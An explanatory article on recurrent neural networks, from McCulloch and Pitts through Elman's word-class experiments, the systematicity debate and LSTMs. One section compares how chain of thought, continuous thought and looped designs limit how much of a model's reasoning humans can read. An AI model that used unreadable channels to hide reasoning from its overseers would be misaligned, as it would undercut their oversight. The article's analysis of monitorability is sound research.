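# Recurrent neural networks as models of memory and thought

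## How a recurrent network works and where its feedback goes

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that feeds some of what it has computed back into itself, so each step depends on earlier steps as well as on new input. In a feedforward network, information passes from input to output without looping back. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts drew this distinction in 1943 and pointed out that a loop can sustain a pattern of activity after its cause has ended. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists began to train recurrent networks as models of speech, language and movement. In the 2020s, researchers have been building loops into large language models.

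A network with a loop has memory in a simple sense, because its past affects what it does next. Its usefulness as a model of animal memory or of thinking depends on what the feedback stores, whether the network can use it to plan or to reason over several steps, and whether we can check this by examining the network's internals.

### The update rule

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. The network receives one input per time step, such as a word of a sentence or the outcome of an animal's last choice, coded as a list of numbers. At step t a simple recurrent network makes two calculations:

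h_t = f(W_h h_(t-1) + W_x x_t + b)

y_t = g(W_y h_t)

Here x_t is the current input and h_t is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. W_h is a table of weights, one for each pair of hidden units, and multiplying it by the previous hidden state, h_(t-1), gives each unit a weighted sum of the old activations. W_x does the same for the input. The bias b adds a constant to each unit's total, which makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. The function f is then applied to each total separately. It is often an S-shaped curve that keeps activations within limits such as 0 and 1. In the simplest case it is a threshold, which gives 1 above a certain total and 0 below it. In the second line, W_y weights the hidden units' activations, and g converts the result into the form the task needs, such as a probability for each possible next word, to give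 the output y_t. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the hidden state changes from step to step.

*Serial Order* (Jordan, 1986), a theory of how people produce actions in sequence, uses geometry to explain why the function f matters. A threshold unit divides the space of its possible inputs with a flat boundary. It can therefore compute "both" or "at least one", but not "one or the other but not both", known as exclusive-or, which takes several non-linear units working together. Jordan also describes the network's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. As the network runs, this point traces a path through the space. Some points attract nearby paths, which is one way to hold a memory steady.

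### Counting odd and even

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must report after every digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). This is the string's running parity, and one bit of memory is enough to track it. The stored bit, or state, starts at 0, and each new state is the old state plus the input, modulo 2, so 1 + 1 gives 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1.

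That bit is a memory, because after the fourth digit it still depends on the first. It is also the latest result of a serial computation, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The counter doesn't store the digits themselves. For example, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1 leave it in the same state. A recording of the string would store every digit without doing any counting.

Each step of the count is an exclusive-or of the old parity and the new digit, which a single threshold unit cannot compute but two can. Unit A switches on when the old parity plus the new digit is at least 1, unit B switches on when the sum is 2, and the new parity is A − B. In the update rule, both rows of W_h are (1, −1), both entries of W_x are 1, the biases are −0.5 and −1.5, f gives 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise, W_y is (1, −1), and g leaves its input unchanged.

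| Step | Digit | Old parity | Sum | A | B | New parity (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives an even smaller counter, a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the input digit is 1. The plain update rule does not allow this counter, because the digit sets the weight on the old state instead of adding to that state.

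A network can learn such weights through training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on short strings, including a 100-unit network trained on every string of up to ten digits. Sometimes the trained network's error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 digits. This is a little surprising, since training did not penalise errors on strings longer than ten digits. According to their analysis, generalising in this way requires enough training strings and small enough starting weights.

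### Unrolling and training

A loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward chain that performs the same calculation. The chain has one copy of the network for each step, with each copy's hidden state connected to the next copy, and all the copies have identical weights. Unrolling the parity counter over four digits gives a chain of four stages, with one digit entering at each. This equivalence also figures in philosophical disputes about whether recurrence matters to a mind. However, the chain would need another stage to process a fifth digit, which the loop can process without any new parts.

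Unrolling is what makes training practical. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error. Backpropagation finds those directions: starting from the error at the output, it works back through the layers and calculates how much a small change in each weight would have altered the error. Backpropagation through time does this on the unrolled network. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, sets out the procedure and mentions its first practical use, a 1974 model for predicting nationalism and social communications. The state at one step affects the error partly through the state at the next, so the calculation has to begin at the last step and proceed to the first. The same dependence, written forwards for a single weight w inside the loop, is

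dh_t/dw = ∂h_t/∂w + (∂h_t/∂h_(t-1)) · (dh_(t-1)/dw)

The first term is the weight's direct effect at step t. The second is its effect through the previous state. The weight's effect on that state has the same two parts, and so on back to the beginning. Because every copy contains the same weight, the adjustment to that weight adds up the contributions from all the copies.

Long sequences make training harder. A later textbook chapter, also called *Backpropagation Through Time*, points out that in a text of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), the first input passes through about a thousand matrix multiplications before it reaches the final output. So many multiplications tend to shrink the training signal to almost nothing or make it extremely large. This problem led to networks with gates. Another common remedy is to stop the backward pass after a set number of steps, but this favours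 short-term influences.

Backpropagation through time also requires the computer to store the activations from every step until the backward pass reaches them. Werbos notes that this is incompatible with learning in real time, and Jordan thought it was too much to require of a biological system. A network trained this way might therefore be a fair model of how an animal remembers something but a poor model of how the animal learned to do so. Jordan avoided the problem by fixing the weights on the feedback connections, so that ordinary backpropagation could treat the values fed back as one more input.

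### What a transformer does instead

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle the past differently. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and in every layer a mechanism called attention can draw on stored results for all the earlier tokens. The model therefore doesn't have to compress the past into one running state, and can wait to select what it needs. But each token gets a fixed number of layers, and results move only up the stack or on to later tokens, never from a deep layer back to a shallow one. A transformer can still compute parity. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a scheme that combines the digits in pairs, then the pairs in fours, and so on, which takes about log₂ n layers for n digits. This is one of several schemes, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer,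 2026) proves that the minimum is two layers. In either case, the model recomputes the answer from the stored digits, whereas the recurrent counter updates an answer it already has.

Tracking five objects as pairs of them swap places is harder than computing parity, because the order of the swaps affects the result, while the order of the digits doesn't affect parity. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer whose final state for one token enters the calculation for the next. On sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, this model got the final arrangement right 97% of the time, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. When the feedback arrived only once every four tokens, accuracy stayed at 99% on 64 digits of parity but fell from 100% to 20% on 64 swaps.

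Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu give an example in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. They attribute the mistake to the model working out the meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, where the shallow layers processing later words cannot use it. Newer models make this mistake much less often, so the example is better evidence about the design than about what current systems can do.

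### Five routes for feedback

A recurrent network can feed its results back in several ways, which differ in how much information they can carry and how much of it an observer can see.

The output can return as input. In Jordan's network a group of state units receives each output and adds it to a faded version of what the group already holds. With a fading factor μ, the state before step t is

s_t = y_(t-1) + μ y_(t-2) + μ² y_(t-3) + …

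If μ is 0.5, the outputs 1, 0, 1 leave a state of 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The hidden units combine this state with a constant "plan" that selects which sequence to produce. Jordan wanted to explain why neighbouring speech sounds overlap. In the French phrase *une sinistre structure*, a speaker's lips can start rounding for the first vowel of *structure* six consonants early. In the network, neighbouring steps have similar states, which give similar outputs, so one action tends to spread into the next. This kind of feedback carries only past outputs, so anyone who can see them can reconstruct the memory. It would be enough for running parity, where each output is the parity so far. It would fail if the network had to produce no output until the end of the string, because the feedback would contain no information about the digits.

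*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) moved the start of the feedback to the hidden layer. A set of context units copies the hidden layer, unit for unit, and the hidden layer receives that copy along with the next input. The memory can therefore include results that the network has computed but never output. Elman trained such networks on tasks such as predicting the next word and stressed that what they retain depends on the task. The hidden layer has to serve the present output and also be useful one step later, and neither requires a literal record of the past. An observer with access to the network can print every number in its state, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

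In a language model, the loop can run through text. The model writes intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, and reads it back. Each pass through the layers ends with the choice of one token, which enters the first layer on the next pass, so a result from the deepest layer reaches the shallowest. A token carries far less information than a hidden vector. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), includes a test design with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and hidden vectors of 2,048 numbers. One token from that vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, while one vector, at 16 bits per number, can hold 32,768. But the tokens accumulate, and later passes can use all of them. People can also read them, although the text may omit work done inside a pass, and some training makes it garbled.

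In continuous thought, the model does not choose a token. It feeds its final hidden vector straight back in as the next input, which preserves the whole vector but leaves no word to read. It may still be possible to check which words the vector most resembles. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah leave open whether that would make the vector readable, and assume in their calculations that it does not.

A looped transformer sends its hidden vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a word. This adds computation, but how much memory it adds depends on what the loop keeps. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) measures this memory in bits. A loop that keeps a vector of d numbers, at p bits each, for every one of n positions carries n·d·p bits from round to round. A compressed loop with only s slots carries s·d·p, however many rounds it runs. Zhang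 proved that a compressed loop can do no more than a machine with roughly that much working space. If a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds, a loop with a very small state therefore cannot solve some step-by-step problems that a chain of thought of reasonable length can. This limit does not apply to ordinary looped transformers, because they keep a vector at every position. But Mozer and his co-authors point out that in these models, a state that must change with every new word still moves up through the layers as the text goes on. Looping in effect adds more layers, but it does not return that state to the bottom layer for the next word.

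Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also propose a way to compare how much hidden work these designs permit. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and its opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of such steps that does not pass through something a person can read. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest. A written chain of thought does not change these figures, however long it is, because a person can read every token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that continuous thoughts multiply the figure. Ten continuous thoughts would raise the bound for the smallest Gemma model to about 45,000, nearly four times the bound for the largest.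 These numbers measure how much unseen reasoning a design allows, and a given model may do little of it.

| Route | What an observer can read | Longest hidden run of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output returned as input | The outputs, and so the memory | One time step |
| Hidden state carried forward | Unlabelled numbers | Grows with the length of the sequence |
| Chain of thought | Text | One pass through the layers |
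| Continuous thought | Unlabelled numbers, perhaps their nearest words | One pass, times the number of thoughts |
| Looped transformer | The word that follows the last loop | One loop, times the number of loops |

Two groups at Google DeepMind draw opposite advice from this. Mozer and his co-authors call written reasoning a "cop out" for the small inferences that people make without noticing, such as settling what "bank" means, and they want hidden recurrence to make these inferences instead. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it. The two positions are compatible on the facts but differ over whether the gain in efficiency is worth losing a readable record. The answer depends a good deal on how well researchers can read a hidden state directly.

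### Reading a hidden state

The two-unit parity counter shows why this is hard. Neither unit alone is enough to tell the parity. A is on in the odd state (1, 0) but also in the even state (1, 1), and B is off in the odd state but also in the starting state (0, 0), which is even. The parity is A minus B, which is 1 in the odd state and 0 in both even states. Jordan calls such a code distributed, meaning that an item corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a network with hundreds or thousands of units, looking at them one at a time may reveal very little.

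The code can also change during a sequence. In the networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained, strings that required the same future answers tended to end at the same hidden vector if they were long, but could keep separate vectors if they were short. The hidden vector for "even" might therefore be different near the start of a string than later on, and a method of reading it that works at one point could fail at another.

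On a task this simple, it is still possible to describe the network's computation completely. Van Rossem and Saxe recorded the hidden vector after every string, treated identical vectors as a single state, and traced which state followed each one after a 0 and after a 1. Early in training, the states formed a branching tree, with a separate state for each string. States then merged until a finite machine remained. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, both members gave the same answers for every possible continuation. The finite machine also explains the network's success on 10,000 digits, since a longer string only reuses the same transitions, all of which are correct.

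For larger networks, researchers usually rely on a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a given fact from the hidden state and test on new states. A probe on the parity counter could learn to subtract B from A and would be right every time. But its success would show only that the hidden state contains the information. If the counter had another unit, C, that copied the current digit but had no outgoing connections, a probe could read the digit from C perfectly even though C had no effect on the rest of the network or its output.

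A researcher can tell the two cases apart with a causal intervention, which means changing the hidden state on purpose and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, the researcher could switch B on when the counter is in state (1, 0) after its second digit. If A − B is the count, the network should then behave as if it had seen an even number of 1s, and every later answer should be reversed. It does this, giving 1, 0 for the last two digits instead of 0, 1. Switching C on or off does not change the answers.

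Neither test shows that the network needed its loop. Showing that requires a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way but without the mechanism under study. A parity network with W_h set to zero throughout training could use only the current digit, so on random strings it would do no better than chance after the first step. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) reports a subtler comparison, which keeps the loop and removes only the non-linear function inside it. Networks with that function in the loop learned running parity with a single layer and fewer than 20 hidden units. When the function was only between layers, networks of one or two layers failed, but networks of four or eight layers came close to zero error once they had more than 50 hidden units. Extra layers could therefore partly make up for the lack of a non-linear loop, but the network had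 to be larger.

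## Elman's network: learning word classes from word order

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman asked how much of language's structure a network could learn from the order of its elements alone. The network had context units that held a copy of the hidden layer's previous state, and it was trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. This training needs no teacher because the next item is itself the correct answer. Magnuson (2025) notes in *Recurrent Neural Networks* that next-word prediction is still central to training large language models.

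### Bits and letters

Elman began with a version of exclusive-or spread out in time. The network read a sequence of 3,000 bits made up of groups of three, such as 1 0 1, 0 0 0, 1 1 0. In each group, the first two bits were random and the third was their exclusive-or, so only every third bit was predictable. The network had one input unit, two hidden units and one output unit. After 600 passes through the sequence, its average error dropped at every third bit and stayed high in between.

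The individual outputs show that the network predicted the exclusive-or of the last two bits at every step. This rule always predicts the third bit of each three-bit group correctly, but it predicts the other bits correctly only by chance. One hidden unit was most active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. The state reflected whether the current bit matched the one before it, and there is no sign that it stored the position within the group.

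A second task needed a longer memory. Elman put the consonants b, d and g in random order and followed each with fixed vowels, to give *ba*, *dii* and *guu*. He represented each letter as a list of six features, such as whether it was a consonant. A network with 20 hidden units learned which vowel to expect and how many times. It could not predict which consonant would come next, but it did predict when a consonant would come. After an *i*, this required remembering whether it was the first or the second, because both have the same features.

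Elman also trained a network to predict the next letter in 200 simple sentences run together without spaces. The prediction error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so a jump in error was a rough clue to where words begin. He did not offer this as a model of how children find words, since children can also use the situation in which they hear the words.

### The tree of words

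For the best-known experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, about 27,000 words in all, from a vocabulary of 29. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. Each word had its own input unit, so the codes for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". The network went through the text six times in training, with no breaks between sentences.

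The network's error against the actual next word was 0.88, little better than the 1 that a network with all its outputs switched off would have scored. Since nobody could predict the exact word from this text, Elman also compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed a given sentence opening. The average cosine between the two lists of numbers was 0.916, where 1 would mean that they had the same proportions.

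To examine the state, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden vector after every word. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar vectors into groups, then joins similar groups until they form a single tree. The first split separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. Among the nouns, the tree separated animate things from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and breakable objects from food.

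The program built its sentences from 13 word classes and 15 templates, such as a human, then "eat", then a food. The classes were therefore in the text by design, and the network recovered them from word codes that contained no information about them. Elman repeated a colleague's comparison of the task to "trying to learn a language by listening to the radio". "Animate" here means only that a word appears in the places the templates reserve for animate nouns.

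Another colleague, Tony Plate, warned that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. The hidden vector after a word also reflects the words before it. Words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages could be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 vectors separately. No occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree came out the same. The paper does not report the more direct check of building the tree from an untrained copy of the network. However, Elman reported in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) that the states of a different network had "no discernible structure" before training.

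Within the branch for "boy", the separate vectors for occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those for occurrences at the end. The branch for "girl" had the same arrangement. Averaging had hidden this pattern in both branches. The state therefore recorded the word along with something about its place in the sentence.

Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of sentences and kept the weights frozen. Zog took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied, and he suggested that people might guess at new words from word order in a similar way. But zog presumably used one of the two spare input units, which were off throughout training and so kept their random starting weights. Nothing in zog's own code could have marked it as a human noun, so its place in the tree must have come from the preceding words, through the context units. The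 test is good evidence that the state carries context, but weaker evidence that the network had learned anything about zog. Nothing in training would have led the network to predict zog either, since the matching output had always been off.

All of these analyses describe the state without changing it. The output depends only on the hidden layer, so some of the difference between the noun and verb states must affect the predictions. The tree does not show which part does, or whether the finer branches affect the predictions at all. A causal intervention could have tested this, for example by shifting the state after "boy" by the average difference between human nouns and breakable ones, then checking whether "eat" became a less likely next word.

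Part of the structure may have no effect. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a small finite-state grammar, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly, but its hidden vectors encoded the whole path taken through the grammar, even though the current state would have been enough. In the networks of van Rossem and Saxe, by contrast, paths that required the same future answers tended to merge.

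### Relative clauses

Sentences of two or three words require little memory. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) moved on to longer sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed", the network has to match the verb to "boys" rather than the nearer "Mary". It also has to register that "boys" is already the object of "chases", a verb that requires one. After "chases", the trained network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and did not predict another noun.

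This network had 70 hidden units, too many to plot, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the paths of the hidden state stayed apart along this direction throughout the relative clause. They came together at the main verb, so the network retained the subject's number only until it no longer mattered.

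The path for "boy chases boy" had a characteristic shape, and a relative clause repeated roughly that shape in a shifted position. A clause inside that clause shifted it further. The size of the shift encoded how deeply a clause was embedded, though the code became unreliable after about three levels. A conventional parser would use a stack, a list to which it adds an item when a clause starts and from which it removes that item when the clause ends. Elman's network had only a position in a continuous space, so its depth limit was gradual and depended on how precisely it could distinguish nearby positions.

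### Starting small

The network learned this language only when Elman staged its training, starting with simple sentences and then raising the share of sentences with relative clauses to 25%, 50% and 75%. When it was trained on the full mixture from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. It sometimes made a verb agree with a distant subject but not with a nearby one, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog".

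Staging the text is a poor model of childhood, because children hear complex sentences from the beginning. In the 1993 paper, Elman therefore used unstaged text and limited the network's memory instead. During the first phase, he reset the context units after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval in stages until there were no resets. The first phase took 12 passes, compared with five for staged text, but the final performance was as good.

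Elman argued that a short memory hides long-range dependencies, so the network first learns from short stretches that behave like simple sentences. From these it learns to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Training changes the weights only gradually, so these early distinctions limit which solutions the network can reach later. He proposed that children's limited memory might help them learn language for the same reason. He also acknowledged that starting small can be harmful. A network trained on only three of the four cases of exclusive-or usually learns the rule "at least one" and then cannot learn the correct rule when the fourth case is added.

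Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit of staged training and found the reverse. They also used an Elman network with 70 main hidden units, and their grammar was close to his. They added limits on meaning. For example, only humans could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. They trained 20 networks in each condition, 240 in all. Staged training did not give the better result in any of the main comparisons. The advantage of starting with the full language grew as relative clauses became more informative about the nouns they described, as they usually are in English. Rohde and Plaut had to remove every link between main and relative clauses, even agreement, and train the final stage only on complex sentences to make staged training help.

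Rohde and Plaut also repeated the experiment with settings close to Elman's, including starting weights between −0.001 and 0.001 instead of their own −1 to 1. Training on the full language from the start still gave a lower error than staged training, 0.088 against 0.107. Both errors were far higher than the 0.0042 they got with their own settings on a similar grammar. This suggests that Elman's training settings account for much of the original failure, although it does not explain why staging worked for his network and not theirs. Rohde and Plaut argued that staging is unnecessary because recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first anyway.

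The 1997 experiments did not test limited memory directly. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, covered both methods and concluded that neither was necessary, and that both became a hindrance as the languages became more like English. They took this to suggest that children may not need special teaching, a restricted memory or innate knowledge specific to language. In a reply with the same main title, Marcus (1999) questioned whether such networks could remove the need for learning devices specific to language. Generalizing from these networks to children is certainly a big step, since Rohde and Plaut's language had 26 vocabulary items.

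Training on simple examples first may still help with other tasks. Rohde and Plaut allowed that it might be necessary when a network has to remember something across a long stretch of unrelated input. Neuroscience News' *Kindergarten for AI* describes recurrent networks that learned complex decision tasks faster after practicing on easy ones, an approach based on experiments with rats. But Elman's claim has not held up well as an account of how networks learn grammar.

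### Nested clauses in networks and people

The networks' difficulty with deep embedding could support their use as models of people, who also struggle with it. Most readers lose track of who did what in "The cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", even though the sentence is grammatical. Rohde and Plaut's networks were nearly perfect with one relative clause, good with two and much worse with three or four.

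In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), Christiansen and Chater systematically compared networks with people. They trained the networks on small artificial languages with three kinds of structure. In a nested structure, the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, so the last noun goes with the first verb. In a crossed structure, which Dutch allows, the first noun goes with the first verb and the second with the second. A right-branching sentence, such as "the mouse saw the dog that chased the cat", finishes one clause before it starts the next. People find right-branching sentences the easiest and nested ones harder than crossed ones, and the networks had the same order of difficulty. This supports the networks as models of human performance, because nesting would be the most natural of the three structures for a parser with a stack.

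The networks also reproduced a specific human mistake. After three nested nouns, English requires three verbs, but Christiansen and Chater's networks favoured an ungrammatical continuation with only two. English readers often prefer the faulty version too. One explanation is that readers reach the limit of their memory and forget that another verb is due. However, Dutch speakers make the mistake in English but not in Dutch. This difference is hard to explain by a general limit on memory and fits better with learned expectations about each language.

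The agreement between the network and people is qualitative. A badly trained network would also fail on difficult sentences, so the order of difficulty is better evidence than the failures themselves. Even so, this evidence concerns how people process sentences under pressure, and some philosophers and linguists think that what people can understand in principle is more important.

### The systematicity objection

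Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this case in 1988 against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. If the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, as a computer program builds expressions from symbols, systematicity follows, because both thoughts need the same parts and the same rule for combining them. But a network can learn one sentence without the other. If it learns both, that is because of its training, so its design does not explain why people are systematic in general. And if a designer builds symbols and rules into the network, they argued, the network is only a new way of running the older kind of theory.

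Elman's 1991 paper quotes a passage in which Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a mind must represent which concepts are active independently of how they combine. If a network merely switches on units for "John", "loves" and "Mary", the active units don't indicate who loves whom.

In Elman's networks, a single hidden-state vector could identify both a word and its role, without a separate symbol for either. In the 1991 network, subject nouns occupied one region of the space and object nouns another. In the 1990 network, the difference between two uses of "boy" resembled the difference between the same two uses of "girl". These results are a good reply to the charge that networks have no way to represent roles. But they don't show that a network is guaranteed to handle a noun in a role excluded from its training, because Elman trained his networks on the same nouns as both subjects and objects.

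Later experiments did withhold combinations. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the early results as inconclusive. In one study, recurrent networks sometimes failed on new pairs of items, while in two others they behaved systematically when predicting words. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni then set a harder test in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which introduced SCAN, a set of commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions. A model might learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", and then have to carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni point out that a person who learns the made-up adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

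Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks that read a whole command and then write out the actions, including versions with gates and with attention. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample. They did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training, or new combinations of a word they had learned in isolation. The length test is arguably less informative, since recurrent networks have difficulty with long sequences in any case. Loula and colleagues therefore designed a test in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) that used only familiar words in new combinations, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more than before, but still not as if they were applying a rule.

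*Jump to better conclusions* objects that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, which makes both good and bad scores harder to interpret. It also cites work by Liska and colleagues, who trained many identical recurrent networks from different starting weights to combine functions. A small number learned to do so properly. This result is perhaps the most informative for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because it shows that the design allows a systematic solution but that training often fails to find it.

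The more recent successes come from transformers. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* that an OpenAI model solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the length test, from 14 examples. Their method had the model break each command into smaller ones and solve them in order, so the result depended partly on written intermediate steps. SCAN was also already public, so it may have been in the model's training data.

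Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a small transformer on a long series of tasks, each with its own invented words and rules, so it had to learn a new system from a few examples each time. It then matched people's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and made some of the same kinds of error. It also solved SCAN's tests of new word combinations, but still failed on longer outputs. The same architecture with ordinary training did much worse on the new combinations, so the improvement probably came from practice rather than the architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this concedes their point that the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. But if people also become systematic through years of practice with language, an explanation of the human ability may not need such a guarantee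 either.

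## LSTM language models: long memory and units that can be read

Elman's networks matched a verb to a subject a few words back. Ordinary text requires longer memory, since a quotation can stay open for hundreds of characters. Simple recurrent networks rarely learn to span such distances, because the training signal has to pass back through every step in between.

### Why the training signal fades

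Consider a network with one hidden unit. In backpropagation through time, each step multiplies the effect of an earlier state on a later one by

∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) = w · f′(a_t)

Here w is the weight on the unit's connection to itself, a_t is the unit's total input at step t, and f′(a_t) is the slope of the function f at that total. Over 100 steps, the effect is the product of 100 such factors. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, so an error at the end of the sequence hardly changes the weights in response to what happened at the start. If each factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and a single adjustment can be large enough to ruin what the network has learned. Researchers call the training signal a gradient and these two problems vanishing and exploding gradients. Vanishing gradients are more common. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, has a slope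 of at most 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the signal falls below a millionth of its original size within ten steps.

Sepp Hochreiter described the vanishing gradient problem in his diploma thesis in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed it in 1994. The 1994 paper found a trade-off between storing information reliably and learning to do so. A network has a reliable memory if it pulls slightly disturbed states back to where they were. But in such a network a small change in an early state makes almost no difference later, which means the gradient vanishes. A simple recurrent network can therefore remember something for a very long time if it has the right weights, as the parity counter does, but training is unlikely to find those weights.

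Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* that capping the size of the gradient keeps it from exploding. However, a cap cannot restore a gradient that has vanished.

### A memory cell with gates

In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that does address vanishing gradients, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. Besides the hidden state h, it carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c. In its usual modern form, the update is

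f_t = σ(W_f [x_t, h_(t-1)] + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i [x_t, h_(t-1)] + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o [x_t, h_(t-1)] + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g [x_t, h_(t-1)] + b_g)

c_t = f_t · c_(t-1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The square brackets join the current input and the previous hidden state into one list. The function σ is the logistic curve, and tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. The first three lines compute the gates, with one value per cell. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so a cell could add to its contents but could not directly clear them. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added that gate a few years later.

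An empty cell with an input gate of 1 and a candidate value of 0.8 stores 0.8. If the input gate then stays at 0 and the forget gate at 0.999 for 100 steps, the cell ends at 0.8 × 0.999^100, or about 0.72. With a forget gate of 0.9, it would end at about 0.00002. The gradient along the direct path from cell to cell shrinks at the same rate, because each step multiplies it only by the forget gate and not by the slope of an S-shaped curve. With a forget gate of 0.999, about 90% of the gradient remains after 100 steps.

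A forget gate can easily stay close to 1. The logistic curve flattens at the top, so any total input above about 7 gives at least 0.999, whereas a simple network would need the product of its weight and its slope to be near 1 at every step. The gate also depends on the input, so the network can hold a value for a whole clause and then clear it in one step. To hold a value, the input gate must also stay very close to 0. With the forget gate at 0.999, an input gate of 0.01 and a candidate of 0.5 would add about 0.48 to the cell over 100 steps.

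The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design from 2014 with no separate cell. One gate, z, blends the old state with a candidate for the new one:

h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t-1) + z_t · h̃_t

A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate h̃_t. Karpathy and his co-authors compared simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs with nearly equal numbers of parameters, the values learned in training. They trained each network to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. Among single-layer networks with about 400,000 parameters, the LSTM's error on new text was 1.189, the GRU's 1.198 and the simple network's 1.342. With about 50,000 parameters, the LSTM was no better than the simple network.

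### Cells for quotation marks and line length

Because the gates act on each cell separately, a single cell can hold one fact for a long time. Karpathy and his co-authors looked for such cells in LSTMs they had trained on *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the Linux source code (6.2 million characters). They coloured each character of a text by the value of one cell and looked for patterns.

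One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the line break. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on code, some cells switched on inside comments or after "if", and one cell's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked quotations over about 230 characters, although training had sent the error signal back through only 100. Karpathy and his co-authors suggested that such cells first develop on short examples and then generalise to longer ones.

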